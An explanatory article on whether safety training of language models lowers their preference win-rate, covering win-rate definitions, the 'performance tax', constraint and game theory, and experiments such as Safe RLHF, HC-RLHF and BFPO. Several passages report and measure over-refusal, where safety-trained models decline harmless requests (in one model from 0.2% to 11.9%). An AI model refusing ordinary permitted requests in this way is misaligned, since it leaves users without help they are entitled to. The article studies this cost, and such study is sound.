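# Does training language models against harmful outputs lower their preference win-rate?

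## What a preference win-rate, a safety win-rate and a performance tax are

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible response. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of general text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller amounts of data chosen to make it useful as an assistant. Some of that data usually concerns harm, such as encouragement of violence or invasions of privacy. A model that has learned to avoid harmful outputs may also answer other questions more cautiously, or decline harmless requests. Experiments can test whether this happens often enough to make people prefer its answers less, but the result depends on who judges the answers and which model they are compared with.

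### How developers fine-tune a model

The usual recipe has three steps, which *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes based on OpenAI's account of its own models. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers written by people. A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives probabilities to responses. The policy that SFT produces usually serves as the reference policy for the later steps.

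In the second step annotators compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these marks the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

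The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the model towards responses that score well. Unchecked, this process can push the model far from sensible language, so the developers subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from the other. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, which limits how much training can improve helpfulness or change harmfulness.

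Measuring harm requires a separate scorer. The public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF marks the more helpful response in each pair and separately labels each response's harmfulness, using three levels of severity. A cost model trained on such labels scores each response, with lower scores meaning safer responses. Developers can build the cost into training, for instance by setting a ceiling on it, or use it only to measure the result.

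In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) used it only to measure. They started from Gemma-2 2B-IT, a small Google model already tuned to follow instructions, applied SFT on a public set of example answers, and then trained it on prompts and preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also replaced the reward model with a judge, a classifier that reads two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better.

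### Three ways of counting a win

Every win-rate is based on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from an opponent. The preference win-rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tested model's response. The judge may be a person, another language model or a trained classifier, and each kind has its own biases.

A win-rate depends on how ties are counted. When a judge returns probabilities, the two sides' probabilities sum to 1, so an even verdict gives each side 0.5. When human voters can declare a tie, the researcher must choose how to count it. With five wins, three losses and two ties, for example, the win-rate is 50% if a tie counts as a loss, 60% if it counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the researcher excludes ties. These differences are as large as many of the drops researchers would want to detect, so two published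 win-rates are comparable only if both follow the same rule. Counting a tie as half a win matches how the probability judge treats an even verdict and keeps the two sides' win-rates adding up to 100%.

The safety win-rate uses the cost model instead. Horwitz and colleagues define it as the fraction of pairs in which the model's response has the lower cost, so an exact tie is not a win. The measure is relative, so a harmful response wins against a more harmful one. A trivial difference in cost on an innocent prompt also counts as much as the difference between a refusal and instructions for a weapon.

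A side's combined win-rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its response and that response is also the safer one. Horwitz and colleagues call a comparison inconclusive if neither side meets both conditions, so the two sides' combined win-rates do not add up to 100%.

The three figures can move in different directions, as an invented example with ten prompts shows. A developer trains a model on preference data alone and compares it with an opponent. The judge prefers the model's response on 6 prompts, the response is safer on 7, and it is both preferred and safer on 4. The developer then trains the same model again with a safety objective added. Against the same opponent, its response is now preferred on 5 prompts, safer on 9, and both on 5.

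| | Without the safety objective | With the safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred and safer | 4 | 5 |
| Preferred only | 2 | 0 |
| Safer only | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| **Preference win-rate** | 60% | 50% |
| **Safety win-rate** | 70% | 90% |
| **Combined win-rate** | 40% | 50% |

The combined figure rose by ten points while the preference figure fell by ten. Anyone who saw only the combined figure would think the second model was simply better, and could not tell that the judge liked its answers less often.

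If preference and safety were independent across prompts, the combined win-rate would be the product of the two separate win-rates, which is 42% for the first model and 45% for the second. A large enough gain in safety raises the combined win-rate even while preference declines, so a claim about preference needs the preference win-rate itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models, argues on broader grounds for reporting capability and safety behaviour separately instead of combining them into one score.

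An average also hides how the wins are spread. The win-rate is 60% if a judge gives the model a 0.6 probability of winning on each of ten prompts, or if it gives a probability of 1 on six prompts and 0 on the other four. Tail-sensitive training treats these two cases differently because its objectives give extra weight to the four losses. These objectives include conditional value at risk, which is the average over a stated fraction of outcomes taken from the worst end, and entropic risk, which is an exponentially weighted average.

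### The performance tax as a difference between two trained models

The performance tax is the fall in preference win-rate that safety training causes. Measuring it takes two models, one trained with the safety component and one without, and the same opponent, prompts and judge for both:

tax = win-rate of the model trained without it − win-rate of the model trained with it

In the ten-prompt example the tax is ten percentage points, though ten prompts are too few for a reliable estimate. A researcher could also compare the two models directly and measure how far the safety-trained model's win-rate falls below 50%. The two methods can give different numbers, because a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

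A causal claim requires holding everything else fixed. Horwitz and colleagues come close to this in their main comparison. Their risk-neutral models, which optimise the average outcome, and their tail-sensitive models started from the same SFT checkpoint and shared the learning rate, batch size and ten passes through the data. They differed only in how the loss was aggregated and how groups were sampled. This sort of comparison could support the claim in their abstract of "robustness without a performance tax".

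The difference between the two groups measures only the performance lost by putting extra weight on bad outcomes. It excludes any loss from the safety training that both groups shared. The judge that supplied preferences during training was trained partly on safety labels, so even the risk-neutral models had received some training against harm.

It is tempting to use the starting model as the baseline instead, since it is always at hand. It cannot serve. Suppose that the SFT model in the example, before any preference training, had won 30% of its comparisons. Preference training alone took it to 60%, and preference training with the safety objective took it to 50%. Measured from the start, the safety-trained model has gained 20 points and there seems to be no tax at all. What the researcher sees is

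change from the starting model = gain from preference training − tax

and one observed number cannot fix two unknown ones. The mistake can also run the other way. If the preference training itself went badly, for reasons unrelated to safety, a comparison with the starting model would charge the whole loss to safety.

Some real figures give an idea of how much this matters. Horwitz and colleagues report combined win-rates on the worst eighth of a random sample of prompts: 2.5% for the SFT model, 27.1% for a risk-neutral model and 37.1% for their best tail-sensitive one. The last is 34.6 points above the starting model, but 24.6 of those points came with ordinary preference training. The remaining ten are not a clean measure of tail-sensitivity either. The risk-neutral model in that comparison trained against one sampled opponent response at a time, going by its label, whereas the appendix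 describes the tail-sensitive models as using eight, and extra samples may well help on their own. (These are combined figures, so they illustrate the problem of the baseline and do not measure a tax on preference.)

### Alignment tax, safety tax and reasoning accuracy

The term "tax" predates its use here. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. Its entry lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky about added development time and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. This cost can be money or delay as well as lost quality.

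An early application to language models was Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). For this test, the researchers put a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the user's text, rather than fine-tuning the model, and checked whether its abilities suffered. One check was HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, on which the largest models did about as well with the prompt as without it, while small models did worse. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the term for performance losses that come with alignment, "an additional cost for aligning the model", and argued that these losses matter in practice because developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax.

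In both works, the tax is a loss of capability rather than preference. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the alignment tax as worse performance on other language tasks that accompanies improved preference. Under that definition, the developer accepts the tax in exchange for a higher win-rate.

More recent papers often use the term "safety tax", mostly to mean a loss of general ability, especially in reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define it as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. The word "inevitably" is odd in a definition, because experiments should decide whether the loss always occurs. The survey does cite evidence of a loss. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two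 safety datasets and found that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its ability more.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tried to reduce that loss. They suspected that safety training does needless damage when it makes a model imitate fixed example answers from beginning to end, because the first few words mostly determine whether the model complies or refuses. In their method, the model writes its own response to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model then supplies its own probabilities for each word of that response. The copy also receives an instruction that steers it towards refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones. Training moves the first model towards the copy's probabilities, so it changes most where the two disagree.

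The experiments covered five reasoning models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion. The comparison method, ThinkSafe, fine-tunes on fixed answers the model wrote beforehand. On average, the new method scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on a composite of safety and over-refusal (declining harmless requests), and 3.04 points higher on reasoning, averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

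| Average reasoning score | Before safety training | After ThinkSafe | After on-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

The starting model is a reasonable baseline in this study because its other training was already complete and the researchers added only the safety stage. ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores in all five models. The new method raised them in two and lowered them in three, including a drop of almost four points in the smallest model. The gain of 3.04 points is relative to another form of safety training, so it does not mean that the performance tax has disappeared.

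This study did not measure preference win-rate, but its other results suggest how far a tax on win-rate can diverge from a tax on reasoning. After on-policy self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned slightly better than before, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.2% to 11.9%, averaged over two test sets. Tests of mathematics and programming do not measure such refusals. Someone whose harmless question is refused would presumably prefer an answer from the original model, so the training could lower win-rate even when reasoning scores do not fall.

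A model's preference win-rate can also rise while its abilities decline. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* reports that reinforcement learning on a preference-type reward severely lowered performance on a collection of general language tasks, compared with the SFT baseline. A judge who compares chat responses may never test the model on those tasks, so the win-rate might not reflect the loss.

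## What theory predicts about the cost of safety

Optimisation theory predicts that adding a safety constraint cannot raise the highest achievable value of the quantity that training maximises. It does not predict how much that value will fall, if at all, and safety training could still raise the win-rate when a judge compares responses.

### The constraint argument

Suppose a developer looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus the KL penalty, and then adds a rule that the average harmfulness score of the policy's outputs must not exceed some ceiling. The rule can remove policies from consideration but cannot add any, so the highest achievable value of the training objective either falls or stays the same. It stays the same when the best policy overall already met the ceiling.

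Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, worked out what the best constrained policy looks like. They replace the reward *r* with *r* − λ*c*, where *c* is the cost and λ is a single number, zero or greater. For a given λ, the best policy is

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp((r − λc) / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the sign ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. Raising λ moves probability away from costly responses. The average cost never rises as λ grows, so a simple search finds the value at which it meets the ceiling. That value works as a price of harm: it is the rate at which the objective would improve if the developer relaxed the ceiling slightly. When the constraint does not bind, the price is zero.

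The method requires at least one policy whose average cost is strictly below the ceiling. Under that condition, finding the right λ solves the original problem. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also proves this result for its version of safe preference training.

In a hypothetical example of how large such a tax can get, a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 1.

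| Response | Reward | Cost | Probability without a ceiling | Probability with a cost ceiling of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but harmful answer | 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% |
| Safe answer | 1 | 0 | 24% | 58% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 9% | 22% |

Without a ceiling, the average cost is 0.67, so a ceiling of 0.7 would change nothing. Lowering the average cost to 0.2 requires a λ of about 2.07 and reduces the objective from 1.31 to 0.85. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with these rewards, the constrained model wins about 37% of comparisons with the unconstrained one. Refusals more than double even though they earn no reward, because both harmless responses become more likely as the harmful one becomes less likely, and their ratio stays the same.

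If every response to a harmless prompt has the same cost, the cost term in the formula cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, and the constrained policy answers exactly as it would with λ at zero. Exact optimisation with an accurate cost model should therefore produce no extra false refusals. Where safety training does produce them, the likely causes are a cost model that rates refusals as safer than harmless answers, or a neural network that generalises refusal from dangerous prompts to similar-looking harmless ones.

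### Why a measured win-rate can still rise

The constraint argument applies to the whole objective, including the KL penalty, whereas a judge sees only the responses. If the harmful answer in the example earns a reward of 0 instead of 2, the model without a ceiling gives the safe answer 58% of the time and the harmful one 21%. A cost ceiling of 0.1 raises the share of safe answers to 66%, and the constrained model wins about 52% of comparisons with the unconstrained one. The objective still falls, from 0.45 to 0.41, because the policy has moved further from the reference, which the KL penalty counts but the judge does not.

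Real training is also inexact. The objective is well behaved (concave) if the policy can be any probability distribution, but developers adjust the weights of a neural network. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that the problem is not concave in those weights, so practical methods alternate between approximate improvements to the policy and small adjustments to λ. Either of two training runs can stop well short of its optimum, in which case an inequality between the two optima does not determine which trained model is better.

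A safety constraint may also lower measured reward without lowering the win-rate, because the reward model only approximates what people prefer. A policy that optimises hard against the reward model will find some responses that it scores too highly. If some of these are also harmful, the constraint removes them, and people may prefer the constrained model's answers despite their lower measured reward. Some judges also give credit for safety. A person who sees a dangerous answer beside a polite refusal may well choose the refusal, in which case safety training raises the win-rate on prompts where one would expect it to fall.

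So the theory gives little support to the view that safety training must lower measured scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the evaluation score before safety training minus the score after it, and the constraint argument allows that difference to be negative, meaning a higher score after training. Wang and colleagues trace the idea of a trade-off to image classifiers, which lost some accuracy when trained against deliberately misleading inputs, but that shows only that a loss can occur. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise advise against assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

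### How the mix of prompts changes the drop

A win-rate is an average over prompts, and safety training affects different prompts very differently. Suppose that on 10% of the prompts the answer a judge would prefer is unsafe, and that the other 90% are benign. The model trained without the safety component answers everything. The safety-trained model refuses all of the first group and, by mistake, 2% of the second. Each refusal lowers the model's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 10%. The drop is then

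- 0.10 × 40 = 4.0 points from the prompts where the preferred answer is unsafe
- 0.90 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.7 points from false refusals

which makes 4.7 points in all. On benign prompts alone it would be 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. The two models are the same in both calculations, and only the test set has changed.

The next table varies the mix. The last column assumes a judge who gives credit for safety, so refusing an unsafe prompt raises the chance of winning by 10 points instead of lowering it by 40.

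| Share of prompts where the most helpful answer is unsafe | Drop if the judge penalises every refusal | Drop if the judge rewards refusals of unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 4.7 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 20.4 | −4.6 |

A negative drop is a gain. When half the prompts are unsafe, the same pair of models shows a loss of 20 points or a gain of almost five, depending entirely on the judge. When none are unsafe, the judge's attitude makes no difference, and the false-refusal rate determines the result. A published drop therefore means little without a description of the prompts, and a drop measured on a test set built around harmful requests does not apply to ordinary use.

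The calculation treats every safe response as a flat refusal, which is pessimistic. If the model instead gave a useful partial answer to the unsafe prompts and lost only 15 points on each, the first term would be 1.5 points and the total drop 2.2. The false-refusal rate could also be much higher than 2%. If it rose on all benign prompts by the 11.7 percentage points that Fu and colleagues found in one model, the win-rate would fall by 4.7 points even with no unsafe prompts in the test.

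### Conditional value at risk and entropic risk

An average cost hides the spread of outcomes, just as an average win-rate does. If one response in 100 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, the average is 1, the same as if every response had a cost of 1. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object to average-cost limits because such limits guarantee nothing about rare, severe outputs.

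The two common tail-sensitive measures are easiest to illustrate with win-rates. Policy A wins 70% of its comparisons on each of ten prompts. Policy B also averages 70%, but it wins 85% on eight of the prompts and 10% on the other two.

CVaR at 0.2 is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, which here means the worst two prompts. It is 70% for A and 10% for B. If the fraction doesn't cover a whole number of prompts, part of the next one counts. CVaR at 0.25 covers two and a half prompts, so for B it is (10 + 10 + 42.5) / 2.5 = 25%, where 42.5 is half of the third-worst prompt's 85%.

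Entropic risk uses every outcome. For an outcome X that is better when higher, it is

−(1/γ) × ln(average of e^(−γX))

where γ is the risk parameter. For policy B with γ at 10, the average inside the logarithm is 0.8 × e^(−8.5) + 0.2 × e^(−1), or about 0.074, and almost all of it comes from the two bad prompts. The result is about 26%, against 70% for A.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | 70% |
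| CVaR at 0.2 | 70% | 10% |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 70% | 25% |
| Entropic risk, parameter 1 | 70% | 65% |
| Entropic risk, parameter 10 | 70% | 26% |

Entropic risk approaches the average outcome as its parameter approaches zero, and the worst outcome as the parameter grows without limit. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) describes the values in between as roughly the average minus a penalty for deviations to lower values. The parameter can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the outcomes. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that multiplying all outcomes by a constant multiplies CVaR, but not entropic risk, by the same constant. A parameter of 10 on win-rates between 0 and 1 is therefore equivalent to 0.1 on the same win-rates written as percentages. CVaR is easier to interpret, but Marthe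 and colleagues note that when a decision has many steps, it is much harder to optimise exactly.

Readers comparing papers need to check which tail each one averages. When the outcome is a cost or a loss, the bad tail is the upper tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied financial losses and labelled the measure by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their CVaR at 0.95 averages the worst 5%. Marthe and colleagues, who work with gains, would label the same average 0.05. Horwitz and colleagues use both conventions. In their tables of results, CVaR at 0.125 is the mean over the worst 12.5% of prompts, while their theory uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's form. A level of 0.25 can therefore mean either the worst quarter or the worst three-quarters, which is a far milder objective.

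The constraint argument also applies to these measures. If training optimises exactly, training for the best tail cannot produce a higher average than training for the best average. Suppose policy B improves slightly, to 87% on its eight good prompts. Its average is now 71.6%, so risk-neutral training would produce B rather than A, while training on CVaR at 0.2 would still produce A. Using A instead of B lowers the average win-rate by 1.6 points but raises the win-rate on the two worst prompts from 10% to 70%. In the original example the averages were equal, so the better tail did not lower the average. We cannot tell from theory alone which of these cases a real model resembles.

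### Preference training as a game

The argument so far has relied on a reward model's scores, but preferences can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three kinds of people in equal numbers. Across the whole population, the second of three responses beats the first two-thirds of the time, the first beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the second.

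Their alternative is a game in which two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompts, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers their policy's responses. The two payoffs add up to 1. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy. In the circular example, the equilibrium policy is to give each of the three responses a third of the time.

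As in ordinary preference training, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Write P(π beats π′) for the preference win-rate of π against π′, and KL(π) for the divergence of π from the reference, averaged over prompts. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β KL(π) + β KL(π′)

The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the first player's payoff, which keeps the sum of the payoffs constant. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves that both players use the same policy, π*, at that equilibrium. This policy is risk-neutral because the payoffs depend on the average win-rate.

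A limit on every other policy's win-rate follows in two steps. When π* plays against itself, each side wins half the time and the penalties cancel, so the payoff is 1/2. Because π* is an equilibrium, no other policy can get more than 1/2 against it:

P(π beats π*) − β KL(π) + β KL(π*) ≤ 1/2

Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π beats π*) ≤ 1/2 + β × (KL(π) − KL(π*))

The same expression appears in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which uses the gap between the two sides to measure how far a policy falls short.

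If β is 0.1 and the risk-neutral equilibrium has a KL of 2 from the reference, a policy with the same KL can win at most 50% of its comparisons with the equilibrium. This limit rises to 53% for a policy with a KL of 2.3 and falls to 45% for one with a KL of 1.5. A policy must therefore drift further from the reference than the equilibrium does to win more than half of these comparisons.

The limit can be made exact. At the equilibrium, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(w/β), where w is that response's win-rate against π*, and then rescaled. Horwitz and colleagues state this condition in terms of the model's raw scores. Substituting it into the definition of the KL divergence turns the inequality into an equation with one more term:

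P(π beats π*) = 1/2 + β × (KL(π) − KL(π*) − KL(π from π*))

The new term is the divergence of π from the equilibrium π*, and it is positive for every other policy. A safety-trained policy that has drifted as far from the reference as π* therefore wins less than half of its comparisons with π*. This holds for any kind of safety training, including the risk-sensitive games of Horwitz and colleagues, which replace the average with a risk measure. If a risk-sensitive policy wins more than half of its comparisons with a risk-neutral model, either it has drifted further from the reference or the risk-neutral model was not at its equilibrium.

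In practice the limit may be too loose to help. The KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its words, so the KL divergences of two trained models can easily differ by several units. With β at 0.1, a difference of 5 puts the limit at 100%. To use the limit, a researcher needs to report β and the KL divergence of both models.

The bound also applies to only one opponent and one judge, those used in the game. A text-summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues shows how much the opponent matters. They trained several models from the same SFT model and had PaLM 2, a large language model, judge them in pairs. A conventional model trained on a reward model beat the SFT model 99.0% of the time, and one of the game-trained models beat it 98.2% of the time. Yet the game-trained model won 59.8% of its comparisons with the conventional one. The 0.8-point gap against the SFT model may be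 noise, but because the SFT model loses almost every comparison, win rates against it leave little room to see a difference between the two models.

Another model in that experiment was trained to beat the SFT model, subject to the KL penalty. It did so 94.3% of the time, less often than any of the other trained models. The penalty may explain some of the shortfall, as may the use of PaLM 2 as judge, since training had used a different preference model. Whatever the cause, this result is a good reason not to rely on the theory to predict whether a measured tax will be positive or negative.

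## Experiments that limit average harm

Theory leaves open whether safety training lowers a model's win-rate, so researchers have to train models and compare them. The experiments below add safety to preference training as a second objective or as a limit on average harm. Measuring any drop in win-rate requires a control, which is the same model trained without the safety component. Two of the four recent studies of chat models have something close to this control, and the other two mainly compare one safety method with another.

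### From mixed data to a limit on average cost

Developers first tried to teach models to be both helpful and harmless through a single score. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained one reward model on separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that the result of this approach was sensitive to the settings that balanced the two goals. Models could refuse too readily if they put safety first, or give unsafe answers if they put helpfulness first.

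Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) describe Llama 2's safety score as a threshold on the helpfulness score, and note that people had to label a large amount of safety data for it.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, turned the balance into an explicit constraint. With a reward model and a cost model trained on separate comparisons, the developers look for the policy that solves

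maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0 and average KL divergence from the reference policy ≤ ε

Extra terms in the cost model's training push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

The price of harm, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier, which Safe RLHF adjusts during training. In the simplest form, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
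2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. The algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with a high value of reward − λ × cost, after the usual KL penalty.
4. The algorithm raises λ if the batch's average cost was above zero and lowers it if the average was below zero, never letting λ fall below zero itself.

Suppose a model can give a harmful answer with reward 3 and cost 2, or a safe answer with reward 1 and cost −1, and an answer's value is its reward minus λ times its cost. When λ is 0.5, the harmful answer is worth 2 and the safe one 1.5, so training favours the harmful answer. If each update adds a tenth of the batch's average cost to λ, a batch with an average cost of 1.5 raises λ to 0.65, and the values become 1.70 and 1.65. Another batch with an average cost of 1.6 raises λ to 0.81. The values are then 1.38 and 1.81, so training favours the safe answer.

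The weight on the harm penalty stops changing when the average harm score is zero. In this example, the average is zero when a third of the answers are still harmful, because two safe answers scored −1 offset one harmful answer scored 2. Other researchers constrain the whole distribution of harm scores, for instance with dominance constraints, partly because a limit on the average allows this offsetting.

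### A stricter limit that did not reduce helpfulness

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues worked on another weakness, which is that developers can only estimate the average cost from a sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, changes Safe RLHF in two places. During training it adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average before comparing the sum with the limit, so the model has to stay some distance below it. Afterwards the model takes a test on prompts that played no part in training, and passes if

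average cost + t × (standard deviation / √number of prompts) ≤ 0

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. With the 4,000 test prompts and the 10% failure probability that the researchers chose, t is about 1.28 and the allowance is only 0.02 standard deviations. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average has to be below −0.1. The algorithm returns no model at all if the test fails.

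In all 30 trials with the smallest model, the resulting model passed and met the limit on a large separate dataset, but 30 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The limit itself is also a problem, because nothing in the cost model's training ties a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between scores, and Chittepu and colleagues left out the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero.

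To compare helpfulness, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2-1.5B on the Alpaca set of example answers, and used the same kind of preference data as Safe RLHF. GPT-4o mini judged each pair of answers in shuffled order. The next table gives HC-RLHF's results against Safe RLHF. The overall percentages are for 83 prompts, on which the judge was told to put harmlessness first.

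| Criterion | Prompts | Llama 3.2-3B: lose / tie / win | Qwen2.5-3B: lose / tie / win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83 | 17% / 55% / 28% | 20% / 45% / 35% |
| Helpfulness | 100 | 30% / 15% / 55% | 29% / 14% / 57% |
| Harmlessness | 100 | 29% / 25% / 46% | 33% / 18% / 49% |

HC-RLHF's helpfulness win-rate on Llama is 62.5%, with ties counted as half a win. The paper gives no intervals, but a rough 95% interval calculated from the counts is 54% to 71%. The win-rate on the overall criterion is 55%, with an interval of about 48% to 63%, so that result could be noise. Both intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A second training run might produce a different model and win-rate.

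The model with the stricter limit won on helpfulness, although by the constraint argument a stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable value of the objective. Inexact training could explain this. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a lightweight reinforcement-learning algorithm, whereas Dai and colleagues had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is sensitive to its settings. If the Safe RLHF runs also used PPO, part of the gain may come from the difference in algorithms. The judge may also have given credit for safety when scoring helpfulness.

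Neither model in this comparison was trained on helpfulness alone, so the result shows how a stricter safety limit affects helpfulness. On Llama, Safe RLHF wins 80% of helpfulness comparisons against the SFT model and HC-RLHF wins 88%, but those gains combine the benefit of preference training with any loss of helpfulness from the safety limit.

### Putting safety into the preference labels

Reinforcement learning with two scorers takes a lot of compute, and two more recent methods avoid using it. Both build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a reward model. DPO measures how much each response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy, and widens the gap in favour of the response that annotators preferred. It approximates the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

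Plain DPO on helpfulness labels will favour a harmful response if annotators found it more helpful. Zhang and colleagues' bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) gives each pair a target gap that depends on which responses are safe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) at LG AI Research developed SafeDPO, which reorders the responses in a pair or drops the pair.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | BFPO's target gap | SafeDPO's treatment |
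|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 | Keep the order, with a wider margin |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | Keep the order |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | Discard the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | Reverse the order, with a wider margin |

The table shows the gaps that the experiments' settings produce, before BFPO multiplies them by 100. A negative gap means training favours the less helpful response. When both responses are unsafe, BFPO favours the one with less useful detail about how to do harm.

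The two methods also have different aims. BFPO is equivalent to maximising a single reward that multiplies safety and helpfulness together, so safety is a second objective. SafeDPO's exact optimum gives unsafe responses a probability of zero, which is much stricter than a limit on average harm.

### Results on general instructions

Zhang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, a general language model, and used 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. They measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. To measure safety, they prompted the models to produce harmful content and used a classifier to count the harmless responses.

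| Preference training | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| Safety pairs only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| Both, with plain DPO | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| Both, with IPO | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Both, with BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

BFPO scored 2.3 points higher on helpfulness than the model trained only for helpfulness, while its share of harmless responses rose by 32 points. This suggests that safety training slightly improved helpfulness, though a difference that small could be due to chance. With 800 prompts, roughly the size of the benchmark, each helpfulness score would have a standard error of more than a point, and the paper reports no confidence intervals for its main results.

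The control is also imperfect. The model trained only for helpfulness is Zephyr, which other developers had already released. BFPO's supervised fine-tuning included safety data, and its preference training changed only some of the layers. Either choice could affect the AlpacaEval score.

The rows that use both datasets make a cleaner comparison. Plain DPO had the highest score in the table and the worst safety, even though half of its preference data concerned safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on a simple mixture favours the helpfulness data. IPO, an existing variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap, already recovered most of the safety with an ordinary mixture of labels. It scored 1.6 points lower than plain DPO on AlpacaEval, while BFPO scored 1.4 points lower, and sampling error could explain either difference.

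An ablation that removed parts of BFPO comes closest to isolating the effect of giving safety more weight. BFPO normally trains on batches with equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples. In a version without the constant that shifts the target gaps, the AlpacaEval score was 15.6 with random batches and 12.8 with balanced ones, while the share of harmless responses rose from 88.8% to 92.9%. Balancing the batches thus seems to lower the score by 2.8 points and raise safety by 4.1, although the drop in score is again less than two standard errors.

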